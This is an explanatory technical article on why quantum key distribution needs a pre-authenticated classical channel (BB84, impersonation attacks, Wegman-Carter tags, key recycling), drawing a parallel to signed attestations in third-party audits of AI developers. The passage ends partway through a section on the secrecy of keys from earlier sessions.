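# Prior trust in quantum key distribution and in audits of AI developers

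## What do quantum key distribution and AI attestations set out to do?

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two distant parties obtain the same random string of bits, which nobody else knows, by sending single particles of light and then talking over an ordinary line. Its purpose is to keep messages private. An AI attestation is a signed statement about an AI system, for example that a certain model reached a certain score on a safety test. It gives outsiders evidence about what a company has built. In both cases, a recipient must decide whether a message really came from the sender it names. The recipient can't decide this from the message alone, so some trust has to exist beforehand.

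### Why two parties want a shared secret key

By convention, the sender is Alice, the receiver is Bob and the eavesdropper is Eve. Suppose Alice and Bob share a random string of bits, the key. Alice adds each bit of her message to the corresponding bit of the key, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and sends the result. Bob adds the key again and recovers the message. Eve sees only the sums, and every message of that length fits them equally well, so she learns nothing except the length. This scheme, the one-time pad, has information-theoretic security, meaning that it is secure even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. The key must be as long as the message, and Alice and Bob can use it only once, so they need a steady supply of fresh key.

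Most internet traffic gets its keys from public-key systems such as RSA, which let two parties agree on a key over an open line. The security of these systems rests on the difficulty of a mathematical problem, such as factoring large integers. A large quantum computer could factor them efficiently, and Eve can record traffic today and decrypt it when she has one. QKD avoids this dependence, but Andriolo, Vasquez and colleagues (2026) point out a drawback in *Quantum Key Distribution with Imperfections*: the security proof depends on the physical behaviour of the equipment.

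### The BB84 protocol

The standard QKD protocol, BB84, is named after its inventors, Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard, and the year 1984. *Quantum cryptography* (Bennett and Brassard, 2020), a reissue of the original paper, describes how Alice encodes each bit in the polarization of a single photon, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. For each bit, she randomly chooses a value, 0 or 1, and one of two bases, each a pair of perpendicular directions. In the rectilinear basis, a horizontal photon stands for 0 and a vertical one for 1. In the diagonal basis, a photon at 45 degrees stands for 0 and one at 135 degrees for 1. She then sends the photon to Bob.

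Bob does not know which basis Alice used, so he picks one at random to measure each photon. A photon polarized at angle α passes through a filter set at angle β with probability cos²(α − β). If Bob picked Alice's basis, the two angles differ by 0 or 90 degrees, so the outcome is certain and he reads her bit. If he picked the other basis, they differ by 45 degrees, so the probability is one half and his bit is random. His measurement also gives the photon a new polarization, so no later measurement can recover the old one.

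Eve doesn't know Alice's basis either. She cannot copy the photon and wait to hear which basis was right, because quantum mechanics rules out a device that clones unknown states. She has to guess a basis, measure the photon, and send Bob a replacement. If she guesses wrong, the replacement gives Bob a random result even when he measures in Alice's basis.

Once the photons have arrived, Alice and Bob talk over a classical channel, which can be an ordinary internet connection. Bob announces the basis he used for each photon but not the result. Alice replies which bases match hers, and both discard the other positions, about half of the total. This step is called sifting. Six photons might turn out as follows:

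| Photon | Alice's bit | Alice's basis | Bob's basis | Bob's result | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | rectilinear | rectilinear | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | rectilinear | diagonal | 1 (random) | no |
| 3 | 0 | diagonal | diagonal | 0 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | diagonal | rectilinear | 1 (random) | no |
| 5 | 1 | diagonal | rectilinear | 0 (random) | no |
| 6 | 0 | rectilinear | rectilinear | 0 | yes |

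Alice and Bob now share the bits 1, 0, 0 without ever having mentioned them on the classical channel.

Next they test for eavesdropping. They choose a random subset of the remaining positions, announce their bits there, count the disagreements, and throw the announced bits away. Bennett and Brassard suggest a subset of about one third. If Eve has measured and replaced every photon, she knows half of the bits for certain, but she has caused disagreement in a quarter of the remaining positions. The chance that 50 compared bits would all agree is then (3/4)⁵⁰, less than one in a million. Versions of the protocol differ in how they pick the test positions. *FVQKD* (2026), a computer-checked security proof, covers a version in which Alice and Bob use the positions where both chose one basis for the test and those where both chose the other for the key.

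In the 1984 version, Alice and Bob discarded the whole transmission if they found a disturbance. Real equipment always produces some errors, because optics are never perfectly aligned and detectors sometimes click when no photon has arrived. Alice and Bob cannot tell these errors from ones caused by an attack, so they assume Eve caused them all and calculate how much she could have learned. Nath, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Practical QKD Post-Processing Algorithms Using a GUI-Based Simulation Framework*, give 11% as the highest error rate at which the ideal protocol, with one-way processing, can still yield a key, so Alice and Bob abort if the rate is higher.

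Below it, they correct the errors. In a widely used method called Cascade, they cut their strings into blocks and compare the parity of each block (whether it has an even or odd number of ones). A mismatch means that the block holds an odd number of errors. They keep halving the block and comparing parities until they find one wrong bit, which Bob flips. Then they shuffle the positions and repeat with larger blocks. At an error rate of 3%, the first blocks are 24 bits long. Eve hears every parity and can learn up to one bit about the string from each.

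The last step, privacy amplification, removes what Eve has learned. Alice picks a function at random from a suitable family and announces it, and she and Bob each apply it to their string to get a shorter one. For example, if Eve knows one of two bits and Alice and Bob keep only the sum of the two modulo 2, Eve knows nothing about what they kept. The functions used in practice mix thousands of bits in a similar way.

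How much shorter the string becomes depends on the error rate Q. For very long transmissions in the ideal case, the fraction of bits that survives correction and shortening is

1 − 2H(Q), where H(Q) = −Q log₂ Q − (1 − Q) log₂(1 − Q).

One H(Q) accounts for the parities that Eve overheard, and the other for what she may have learned from the photons. At Q = 3%, about 61% of the bits survive, and at 11% the fraction reaches zero. If Bob detects a million photons, about 500,000 survive sifting, and some 333,000 remain after Alice and Bob use a third of those to test for errors. At a 3% error rate, they end with roughly 200,000 secret bits in the ideal limit. Nath and colleagues stress that the yield is well below this at practical block sizes, because a finite sample gives only an estimate of the error rate, and Alice and Bob have to allow for the true rate being higher.

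### Authenticity, and the tools that provide it

Every step after the photons are sent and measured takes place on the classical channel. Eve may listen to all of it, but the protocol is not secure if she can inject or alter messages. Bennett and Brassard assumed that she could not, and Andriolo and colleagues still list such an authenticated channel among the assumptions of QKD. Usenko, Acín and colleagues (2026) note in *Continuous-variable quantum communication* that without it, Eve could impersonate each party to the other.

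A message is authentic if it came from the sender it names and nobody altered it on the way. *Authentication in Quantum Networks* (Battarbee, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) describes authentication in these two parts, as tying data to an identity and detecting tampering. Secrecy is a separate property, so a public announcement with a valid signature is authentic but not secret. A message encrypted with a one-time pad is perfectly secret, but Eve can still flip any bit of it in transit. If she knows which bit distinguishes "buy" from "sell", she can change one to the other without learning which was sent.

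A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, the hash. With a good one, nobody can feasibly find two different files that have the same hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint: if one bit of the file changes, the hash changes too. A hash needs no key and anyone can compute it, which means that it identifies a file but carries no information about who sent it. (The functions in privacy amplification also go by the name of hash functions, but they are a different tool with different guarantees.)

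An *authentication tag* is a short string that Alice computes from a message and a secret key. Bob, who holds the same key, recomputes the tag and checks that it matches the one he received. Eve doesn't have the key, so she has only a small chance of producing a valid tag for a message of her own. A valid tag therefore convinces Bob that the message came from Alice, but he can't use it to prove this to anyone else, because he could have made the tag himself.

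A *digital signature* removes that limit by using two keys. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone, including a third party, can check the signature with the matching public key, here called the verification key. Only the holder of the private key can produce signatures that pass.

A *certificate* is a signed statement that a verification key belongs to a particular person or organisation. The signer is usually a certification authority, a body whose own key the recipient already has. A certificate thus lets the recipient trust a new key on the basis of one they already trust.

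These tools need different properties in the key that the recipient starts with. A pre-shared key, the secret that Alice and Bob hold before the protocol starts, must be secret and correct. If Eve has a copy, she can forge tags, and if Bob has accepted a key from Eve believing it was Alice's, he will accept Eve's messages as Alice's. A verification key must be correct but need not be secret, so Alice can print it in a newspaper. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, requires users to protect the integrity of the public key but not its secrecy. It also warns that if users do not check who owns the key, anyone with a working pair of keys could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The signature would pass because it matches the key. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), written for signatures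 that should withstand quantum computers, still calls for separate assurance of the signer's identity and of possession of the private key.

### Attestations and the auditor's signed report

In AI auditing, the recipient is an auditor and the sender is a developer, the company that trains a model and usually also runs it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the auditing of leading developers as rigorous third-party verification of their safety and security claims, together with an assessment of their systems and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. That access is hard to arrange. A developer may be unwilling to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. An auditor may want to keep test questions from the developer, who could otherwise prepare the model for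 them.

The developer can run the tests itself and report the scores, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported results as giving very little confidence on their own. An attestation adds a signature, which ties the report to the holder of a private key, and hashes, which tie it to particular files. If the auditor later obtains the hash of the model that the public is using, the auditor can compare the two hashes to check whether it is the same model that was tested.

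Suppose a developer sends an auditor the statement "the model with hash H scored X on test T", a digital signature on it, and the key to verify the signature. For *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that produces similar statements, except that a protected part of the processor signs them. In one run, a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.4% on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. The attestation includes hashes of the test code and test data as well as of the model, since "test T" could otherwise mean any version of the test.

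The signature passes the auditor's check, which shows that someone with the matching private key signed exactly this statement and that nobody has changed it since. But the verification key arrived with the report, so an impostor could have made a new pair of keys, written a report with any H and any X, signed it, and sent the new verification key along with it. That signature would also have passed. Even if the key belongs to the developer, the signature does not show that anyone ran the test.

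Bob is in a similar position when he receives the first message about bases with a tag supposedly from Alice. He can check the tag only with a key that he already holds and believes to be hers. Bob and the auditor must therefore each believe something before their first check can be informative.

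## Why does QKD need an authenticated channel first?

Alice and Bob test for errors to detect an eavesdropper who measures the photons travelling between them. An impersonator can pass this test by running the whole protocol separately with each of them, posing as the other, because neither run is disturbed. An authenticated channel prevents this impersonation, but QKD cannot supply that channel by itself.

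### Measuring and resending

Suppose first that Eve can interfere with the photons but only listen to the classical channel. If she measures and replaces every photon, an attack called intercept-and-resend, she causes errors in about 25% of the bits that Alice and Bob compare.

If Eve measures every photon and the equipment is perfect, the chance that 100 compared bits all agree is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10¹³. With real equipment, Alice and Bob have to tolerate some errors, but they can still detect the attack. Among 1,000 compared bits, Eve causes about 250 errors, give or take 14, while the 11% limit allows only 110. She can stay below the limit by measuring fewer photons. If she measures one in five, she adds only 5% errors, but she also learns less, and Alice and Bob remove what she learned when they shorten the key.

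All of this assumes that the bits Alice announces for the comparison reach Bob unchanged. If Eve can rewrite the announcements, Alice and Bob can no longer rely on the 25% figure for protection.

### Running the protocol with each party

Pacher, Abidin and colleagues (2012), in *Attacks on quantum key distribution protocols that employ non-ITS authentication*, define the basic impersonation attack. Eve builds or buys two QKD devices like those of Alice and Bob, cuts both the quantum and the classical line, and connects one device to each loose end. She then plays Bob to Alice and Alice to Bob:

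| Step | Session between Alice and Eve | Session between Eve and Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Photons | Alice sends photons in random bases. Eve measures them as Bob would. | Eve sends photons with bits and bases of her own choice. Bob measures them. |
| Sifting | Eve announces her bases in Bob's name. Alice replies which ones match. | Bob announces his bases. Eve replies in Alice's name which ones match. |
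| Error test | Alice and Eve compare a sample of bits and find only equipment errors. | Eve and Bob compare a sample of bits and find only equipment errors. |
| Error correction | Alice and Eve compare parities until their strings agree. | Eve and Bob compare parities until their strings agree. |
| Privacy amplification | Alice announces a function. Both apply it and hold the key K₁. | Eve announces a function. Both apply it and hold the key K₂. |
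| Use of the key | Alice encrypts a message with K₁. Eve decrypts and reads it. | Eve encrypts the message again with K₂. Bob decrypts it and suspects nothing. |

Each column is a correct run of QKD. With perfect equipment, the compared bits always agree, whether there are 100 or a million, so comparing more of them doesn't help detect Eve. She can do this without cloning a photon, breaking any law of physics or using a quantum computer. She can also change the message before she passes it on.

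The only sign of Eve's attack is that Alice holds K₁ and Bob holds K₂. Comparing keys over the classical line would not reveal the mismatch, because Eve would answer each of them with the key they expect. They have to compare keys by another route, such as a telephone call in which each recognises the other's voice. Such a call is itself an authenticated channel, and it works because each already knows how the other sounds.

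When nobody authenticates the messages, the same attack breaks any key agreement protocol, quantum or classical. Pacher and colleagues point out that this includes Diffie–Hellman, a widely used classical way to agree on a key over an open line.

### Why physics cannot identify the sender

If the error test passes, Bob can infer that the party talking to him on the classical channel knows how the photons were prepared, and that nobody disturbed them much on the way. Both are true even when that party is Eve. The no-cloning theorem prevents the copying of unknown states, but Eve knows the states she sends to Bob because she chose them.

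A photon polarized at 45 degrees is the same whether Alice's laser or Eve's emitted it. A real laser may have small peculiarities of wavelength or timing, and Bob could in principle check for those of Alice's laser. But that would itself be a form of prior trust, because he would have to know the peculiarities in advance and rely on Eve being unable to imitate them.

The rules of BB84 are public, and Alice needs only random choices to follow them, so Eve can follow them too. If she does, Bob receives photons and messages with exactly the same statistics as he would from Alice. His decision to accept or abort can depend only on what he receives and what he already holds. If he holds nothing specific to Alice, he will accept Eve exactly as often as he would accept Alice, however strict his test is. He can tell them apart only if he starts with something tied to Alice that Eve can't match, such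 as a pre-shared key or an authentic copy of Alice's verification key.

Replacing the classical line with a second quantum one doesn't help, because Eve can impersonate each party on that line too, as *Feasibility of the interlock protocol against man-in-the-middle attacks on quantum cryptography* points out. Dropping classical messages altogether doesn't help either. *Vulnerabilities in Quantum Key Distribution Protocols* describes attacks on two designs, one of which uses no classical communication. Eve prepares an entangled pair, two particles whose measurement results are correlated, and sends one to Bob. He cannot tell that it came from her, so he encodes his bit in it and sends it back, believing it will go to Alice.

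### What can cryptography build from nothing?

Two papers from the early 1990s reach the same conclusion for communication networks in general. The first, Boyd's *Security Architectures Using Formal Methods* (1993), describes a network by its users, the keys they hold and the secure channels that these keys provide. Boyd draws a channel as an arrow from A to B. It is a confidentiality channel if only B can read what A sends, and an authentication channel if only A can have written what B receives. A double-headed arrow stands for a symmetric channel, which exists when A and B share a secret key.

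In Boyd's model, users gain new channels by passing keys to each other, and each kind of key needs a suitable channel to travel on:

- A secret key needs a confidentiality channel.
- A public key needs an authentication channel.
- A key that two users will share needs a channel with both properties.

If the key comes through a third party, there are also conditions on who must trust whom. Boyd proves that a user who has a confidentiality channel leading to her, or an authentication channel leading from her, must have had at least one such channel at every earlier stage. A user who starts with no secret or shared key can therefore never acquire either.

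He applies this to a plausible design with a key centre whose public key everyone knows. A and B each choose a random key and send it to the centre, encrypted with the centre's public key. The centre picks a session key and returns it to each of them, encrypted with the key they sent. Both can tell that the reply came from the centre, but the centre cannot tell who sent the original requests, so A doesn't know who else holds the session key. Boyd's theorem reveals this flaw without any need to examine the messages. A and B began with no secrets, so no exchange with the centre could have identified them. Boyd leaves the source of the first keys outside the model and assumes that people distribute them by physical means, such as a trusted courier.

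The second paper uses a more compact notation. Maurer and Schmid (1994), in *A Calculus for Secure Channel Establishment in Open Networks*, put a dot at the end of an arrow when the user at that end has exclusive access to it:

| Channel | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | no security | an ordinary network connection |
| A →• B | only B can receive (confidentiality) | a mailbox to which only B has the key |
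| A •→ B | only A can send (authenticity) | a notice board behind glass that only A can unlock |
| A •→• B | both | a trusted courier |

They also write above each arrow the time at which the channel is available, because a typical system has channels with some security during set-up and only insecure ones afterwards. Cryptography extends the security of the early channels to the later ones. If a courier brings B a secret key from A on Monday (A •→• B), A and B can use it to secure an open line on Tuesday (A → B). Digital signatures extend only authenticity. If A gives B a verification key over an authenticated channel on Monday, B can authenticate A's messages on an open line on Tuesday.

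In each case, the dots stay with the same users and only the arrow between them changes. Maurer and Schmid state as an axiom that no cryptographic transformation can create a dot or move it from one user to another. From this they derive a condition for secure communication, assuming that insecure channels are always available. A and B can communicate securely from a given time on if and only if, at some earlier time, there was a channel between them with a dot at A's end and a channel between them with a dot at B's end. These may be the same channel, and the arrows may point either way.

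Trusted intermediaries can replace the direct channels. B can authenticate A only if earlier channels form a path from A to B, each channel has a dot at the end nearer to A, and B trusts everyone in between. Maurer and Schmid conclude that cryptography cannot "create" security. A protocol's designer has to find a realistic set of initial channels and trusted parties.

Boyd's proof covers only his model, in which users gain channels only by transferring keys. Maurer and Schmid say that their axiom appears impossible to prove, and the "only if" half of their condition depends on it. Neither model contains a quantum channel, but QKD fits the pattern. It starts with authenticated classical channels in both directions, A •→ B and B •→ A, so both dots are present, and it produces a secret key for A and B. Classical public-key methods can make the same conversion, but their secrecy depends on a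 mathematical problem being hard to solve. The argument about identical statistics rules out using photons to supply a missing dot.

A common criticism of QKD, raised by the US National Security Agency, is that it does not authenticate the source of the transmission, so users also need pre-placed keys or public-key cryptography. Battarbee and colleagues reply that the quantum-resistant public-key cryptography the agency prefers has the same limitation, since its users must also start with the right public key.

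### Proposals to avoid prior authentication

Several groups have nevertheless proposed QKD without a separate authentication step, or without a pre-shared secret. In each case, Alice and Bob still start with something that Eve lacks.

In *Quantum Key Distribution Without Authentication and Information Leakage*, Hu and Li (2026) remove the public discussion entirely. Alice and Bob share two reusable secrets in advance. The first is a string of n bits that fixes the basis for each photon, so they need no sifting. The second is a matrix of zeros and ones, which each of them multiplies by the measured bits to get a final key of k bits. Hu and Li accept that without such secrets Bob has no advantage over Eve, who could take his place. The pre-shared secrets therefore do the job of a separate authentication mechanism.

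These secrets are large compared with the key that each round produces. In one of Hu and Li's examples, a round uses 256 photons and yields 147 bits of key. The basis string has 256 bits, and the matrix contains about 21,600 (147²) random bits. Alice and Bob would need about 150 rounds to produce as many bits of key as the secret bits they started with, although Hu and Li argue that the two secrets can be reused for far longer than that. The practical version adds two more secrets, a text for estimating errors and a key for the first round of error correction.

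Bob notices tampering when a message decrypts to nonsense. Maurer and Schmid had already warned about this kind of check, which works only if the reader can tell a meaningful message from a meaningless one, and fails for ciphers that let Eve flip selected bits. Hu and Li suggest using their keys with the one-time pad, which is such a cipher, so its users would still need authentication tags on their messages.

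*QKD Quantum Channel Authentication* (Kosloski, 2018) describes how to detect an impostor from the error rate. Alice and Bob share a secret K and use a public function to stretch it into a long stream of bits. In one version, Alice adds a bit of the stream to each of her own bits before she encodes it in a photon, and Bob adds the same stream bit to his result. If Eve impersonates Bob, half of her bits are wrong because she doesn't know the stream, though she learns part of it as Alice helps her correct them.

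If Alice corrects every error, Eve knows the stream at the positions that she and Alice kept, about half of the total. In her session with Bob, Eve has to guess the rest and gets half of it wrong, so Bob sees 25% errors. If Alice refuses to correct more than a certain share, Eve learns less and causes more errors. With a limit of 11%, Kosloski's formula gives an error rate of about 45%.

The scheme also requires that Eve cannot finish her session with Alice before she starts the one with Bob. Otherwise she could send Bob photons only at the times for which she knows the stream, and he would attribute the gaps to ordinary losses. It must also be infeasible to compute K from the stream during the session, which is the kind of computational assumption that QKD is meant to avoid. Most importantly, Alice and Bob must already share K, because without it Eve's error rate falls back to zero. *Authentication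 Through Error Estimation in QKD* (2023), a related proposal from Nokia Bell Labs, uses BB84's error test to authenticate both channels, but it also begins with a pre-shared secret key.

A physical unclonable function is a hardware token whose random manufacturing defects determine how it responds to inputs. These defects are meant to be impossible to reproduce in a second token. *Unconditional Authentication in Quantum Key Distribution via Hybrid Entangled Physical Unclonable Functions* (Laurent-Puig, Doosti and colleagues, 2026) uses such a token to generate the first key and describes this as "effectively eliminating the need for pre-shared secrets".

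Alice first enrols the token by recording its responses to many challenges in a private database. She then sends the token to Bob. Later she sends him one of the challenges over a public line, and the token computes a two-bit response. One bit selects which of two entangled states the token produces, and the other selects the basis in which it measures one of the two photons. That photon stays with Bob, and the second goes to Alice. Bob announces his result. Alice looks up the response in her database, measures her photon in the same basis, and checks whether the two results agree or differ as they should. Someone without the token has to guess the response. With 44 error-free states per round, Laurent-Puig and colleagues calculate that a cheater's chance of success is at most 2.5 in 10¹¹, provided that the token's responses are not too biased. Alice and Bob then turn the responses into a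 key for the authentication tags on their QKD messages.

In the experiment, the error rate stayed below 0.6% even at a total loss of 50 decibels. However, the team simulated the token's responses with a model, so the experiment tested the optics and processing but not whether a real token resists copying.

The prior trust lies in the enrolment, when Alice must send the token to Bob "securely" and keep the database secret. If Eve gets the token and keeps it, she can pass as Bob. Battarbee and colleagues therefore list pre-shared hardware as a set-up assumption alongside pre-shared keys. They do see an advantage in hardware, because someone who copies a key in transit has everything, whereas someone who briefly holds a token can try only a limited number of challenges and may not learn enough to imitate it. This holds only if the token is as hard to model as its designers assume, and attackers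 have used machine learning to imitate purely classical tokens. Three of the survey's four authors designed the token on which the experiment is based, but they too caution that claims of "unconditional security" apply only once the set-up is complete.

### How QKD research handles the requirement

If authentication is indispensable, one would expect papers on QKD to specify it. Battarbee and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that many do not. The table counts the works they cite as examples, leaving out a few special cases and the systems that use public-key authentication:

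| Type of work | Specifies secret-key authentication | Mentions an authenticated channel but not how to get one | Does not discuss authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known protocols | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Security proofs | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Laboratory experiments | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Deployments and products | 2 | 1 | 3 |

These examples are not a random sample, so they show that the omission is common but not how common. Among them, BB84 specifies the authentication, while E91, an influential 1991 protocol based on entanglement, does not discuss it.

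The significance of omitting authentication depends on the type of work. A proof that omits it covers only an Eve who listens to the classical channel, not the impersonation attack. In one paper, the researchers defended their trust in an insecure channel by arguing that otherwise "the whole enterprise of cryptography would be hopeless". Battarbee and colleagues consider this a misunderstanding, since any guarantee of authenticity requires some initial trust.

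The gap matters less in a laboratory. The first QKD experiment produced 175 bits of key over 30 centimetres, and Battarbee and colleagues joke that the researchers could have secured their classical messages by whispering. Experiments that aim for a longer range or a higher key rate do not need a complete communication system either.

Battarbee and colleagues find the omission more troubling in reports on city networks and commercial products, whose users would need authentication in practice. But a system may have an authenticated channel even if a report on it doesn't mention one. They cite two papers on the Tokyo QKD network, one of which reports pre-distributed keys while the other does not mention an authenticated channel.

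The clearest error that Battarbee and colleagues describe is in a 2022 paper on electricity grids, in which researchers use QKD keys to authenticate the grid's messages. The paper does not explain how the QKD link itself is authenticated, and its method of authenticating those messages lacks the information-theoretic security that the researchers wanted. Battarbee and colleagues cite a 2025 doctoral thesis on a city-wide network as a recent exception, because Tippmann explicitly implemented the classical authentication for it and measured its performance.

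## How much prior trust does QKD need, and how does it grow?

Alice and Bob can use a 256-bit pre-shared key to authenticate a QKD session that yields about 200,000 new secret bits. They set aside 256 of these for the next session and use the rest to encrypt messages. After the first session, they no longer need a courier as long as most sessions succeed. This works because the key for an authentication tag can be far shorter than the message it protects.

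### Tags that no amount of computing can forge

QKD systems usually compute their tags with a method that Wegman and Carter published in 1981. Alice and Bob publicly agree on a large family of functions, each of which turns a message into a short tag. They use their secret key to pick one function h from the family, and the tag of a message m is h(m). Eve knows the family but not which function they picked.

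The family has to be "ε-almost strongly universal". Cederlöf and Larsson, in *Security Aspects of the Authentication Used in Quantum Cryptography*, define this by two conditions, in which |T| is the number of possible tags:

- For any message m and tag t, exactly a fraction 1/|T| of the functions give m the tag t.
- For any other message m′ ≠ m and any tag t′, at most a fraction ε of those functions also give m′ the tag t′.

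The two messages must be distinct, because if m′ = m and t′ = t, the fraction would be 1 and no family could meet the condition with a small ε.

Each condition limits one attack, provided that Eve knows nothing about the key. If she invents a message before she has seen any tag, her tag is right with probability 1/|T|. If she intercepts m with its tag t, she can use unlimited computing power to discard every key that does not fit. But at most a fraction ε of the remaining keys give her own message m′ any particular tag t′, so Bob accepts her forgery with probability at most ε:

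Pr[h(m′) = t′ given h(m) = t] = Pr[h(m′) = t′ and h(m) = t] / Pr[h(m) = t] ≤ (ε/|T|) / (1/|T|) = ε.

One suitable family uses polynomials. Alice cuts the message into n blocks x₁, …, xₙ and computes

tag = x₁a + x₂a² + … + xₙaⁿ + b.

The key consists of the two secret values a and b, each as long as a block. As a small example, let the blocks be numbers modulo 7, the message (3, 5) and the key a = 2, b = 4. The tag is 3·2 + 5·4 + 4 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 2. Eve sees the message and the tag 2, and wants to change the message to (3, 6). For each possible a, exactly one b fits what she has seen:

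| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b that fits | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Tag of the altered message | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

No tag is right for more than two of the seven remaining keys, so Eve succeeds with probability at most 2/7. The same reasoning works for any number of blocks. Eve's forged tag is right only if a is a root of a certain polynomial of degree at most n. Such a polynomial has at most n roots, so the forgery bound is ε = n/|T|.

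In practice, Alice and Bob can use 64-bit blocks and calculate in a finite field, a number system with 2⁶⁴ elements in which the usual rules of arithmetic hold. A transcript of a million bits has 15,625 blocks, so Eve's chance of forging its tag is at most

15,625 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The tag has 64 bits and the key has 128. Both parties must know the length of the transcript in advance or add a block that states it. Shorter tags also give useful protection. Cederlöf and Larsson consider a 32-bit tag from another family, which Eve can forge with probability 2⁻³¹. If she made one attempt every ten seconds, she would need 680 years on average to succeed.

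### Why the key can be so short

If the transcript were a thousand times longer, the forgery bound with 64-bit blocks would rise about a thousandfold. Adding ten bits to each block would bring it back down, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. The tag would then have 74 bits and the key 148. Each doubling of the transcript needs about one more bit of tag and two more bits of key, so the key grows only with the logarithm of the transcript's length.

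Some families need far more key. Battarbee and colleagues describe an early construction by Wegman and Carter that computes (am + b) modulo a prime p and reduces the result to the length of a tag. The prime must be larger than the number of possible messages, so the key is more than twice as long as the message. With a million-bit transcript, each tag would use over two million bits of key, and Alice and Bob would end the session with less key than they had before. Wegman and Carter later found that a much smaller family was enough if they accepted twice the smallest possible forgery probability.

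Encrypting a message with a one-time pad takes a key as long as the message, while authenticating it takes a shorter one. Battarbee and colleagues attribute QKD's ability to expand a key partly to this difference. If Alice and Bob had to keep their classical messages secret as well as authentic, they could not gain key this way.

### The balance of one session

In the earlier example, Bob detected a million photons at a 3% error rate, and he and Alice obtained roughly 200,000 secret bits in the ideal limit. Bob's list of bases alone is a million bits long, and Alice's replies are of similar length. If each of them tags their own messages once, with a fresh 128-bit key, authentication uses 256 bits, or about 0.13% of the yield.

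Alice and Bob would lose key only if a session yielded fewer than 256 bits, and Cederlöf and Larsson note that large enough sessions avoid this. Each additional tag also uses key, so tagging 100 messages separately would use 12,800 bits, or about 6% of the yield.

Every successful session adds to the supply of secret bits, but Bob's reason to believe that he shares them with Alice still depends on the first key. If Eve breaks the authentication of one session, she learns the keys for the next session's tags. Cederlöf and Larsson point out that she can then break that session too, and every one after it.

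### Reusing part of the key

Alice and Bob must not use the same a and b for two messages. If they did, Eve could subtract one tag from the other, which cancels b, and solve for a. In the example modulo 7, if the tags of (3, 5) and (3, 6) differ by 4, she knows that a is 2 or 5.

They can, however, keep a and replace only b. Since b acts as a one-time pad on the rest of the tag, Eve learns nothing about a from the tags alone. Each further tag then uses 64 bits of fresh key instead of 128. Wegman and Carter proposed this method, called key recycling, and QKD systems already use it.

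*Key recycling in authentication* (Portmann, 2012) found a gap in their security argument. Eve sees the tags, but she also learns whether Bob accepts a message. Each time he rejects a forgery, she can rule out the values of a for which it would have passed. In the million-bit example, that is at most 15,625 of the 2⁶⁴ possible values. Portmann proves that over N messages, Eve's chance of a successful forgery is at most Nε, which the best attack reaches exactly, so this leak is harmless for any realistic number of messages.

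Alice and Bob can even use the secret *a* for another purpose later, such as encryption, but only if Bob rejects messages that arrive too late. Otherwise Eve could hold back a tagged message, wait until the new use reveals *a*, and then deliver an altered message with a valid tag. Without such a deadline, they can still recycle *a* for further tags.

### A scheme that halves the cost

De Lazzari, Stocco and colleagues (2026), in *Send the Key in Cleartext*, reduce the cost in another way. Normally Alice and Bob each need a key for their own tag. In the new scheme, one key serves both:

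1. Alice and Bob each keep a transcript of the session. At the end, Alice computes the tag of her transcript with the key k and sends it to Bob.
2. Bob computes the tag of his own transcript with the same key and compares the two.
3. If they match, he sends k itself back to Alice, unencrypted. If they don't, he sends a failure message.
4. Alice accepts the session only if she receives k.

Bob reveals k only after accepting the tag, and neither he nor Alice will use k again, so Eve gains nothing by reading it. If Bob rejected the tag, Eve has to guess k to deceive Alice. With a 128-bit key and a 64-bit tag, 2⁶⁴ keys are still consistent with the tag she has seen. De Lazzari and colleagues prove that this step adds only |T|/|K| to the failure probability, where |K| is the number of keys. In this example, that is 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

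An earlier scheme also halved the average amount of key used for authentication, by having Alice and Bob take turns authenticating from one session to the next. But De Lazzari and colleagues explain that a failure in one of its sessions also invalidates the session before it. In the new scheme, each session is independent. Several of the new scheme's designers work for the Italian companies QTI and Telsy, and a patent application covers it.

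For the illustrative session, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Key spent per session | Left of 200,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Early Wegman–Carter construction, two tags | over 4,000,000 bits | none |
| Polynomial tags, two fresh keys | 256 bits | 199,744 |
| Polynomial tags with recycling, after the first session | 128 bits | 199,872 |
| One key, which Bob reveals | 128 bits | 199,872 |

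With polynomial tags, the new scheme saves no more key than recycling does. The two savings can't be combined, because Bob reveals the part of the key that recycling would keep. However, the new scheme halves the key that Alice and Bob need for their first session. For later sessions of this size, saving 128 bits hardly matters, but it could help on long or noisy links that yield little key.

Some designers gave up information-theoretic security to use less key. They compressed the message with a public hash function and then computed the tag from the short result. If Eve has enough computing power, she can search for a second message with the same hash, for which the intercepted tag is also valid. Pacher and colleagues used such collisions to break several versions of BB84. Eve has many messages to choose from because she only has to appear to follow the protocol. Pacher and colleagues add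 that these tags were originally meant to let even short sessions gain key, which became less important as equipment improved.

### Are keys from earlier sessions secret enough?

The forgery bound assumes that Eve knows nothing about the key. This can be true of the first key, if a trusted courier delivered it. Later keys come from QKD, and privacy amplification reduces Eve's knowledge of them to very little but not to zero. A key is ε′-perfect if its statistical distance from an ideal key, uniformly random and unknown to Eve, is ε′. De Lazzari and colleagues cite values of ε′ from the literature between about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁵.

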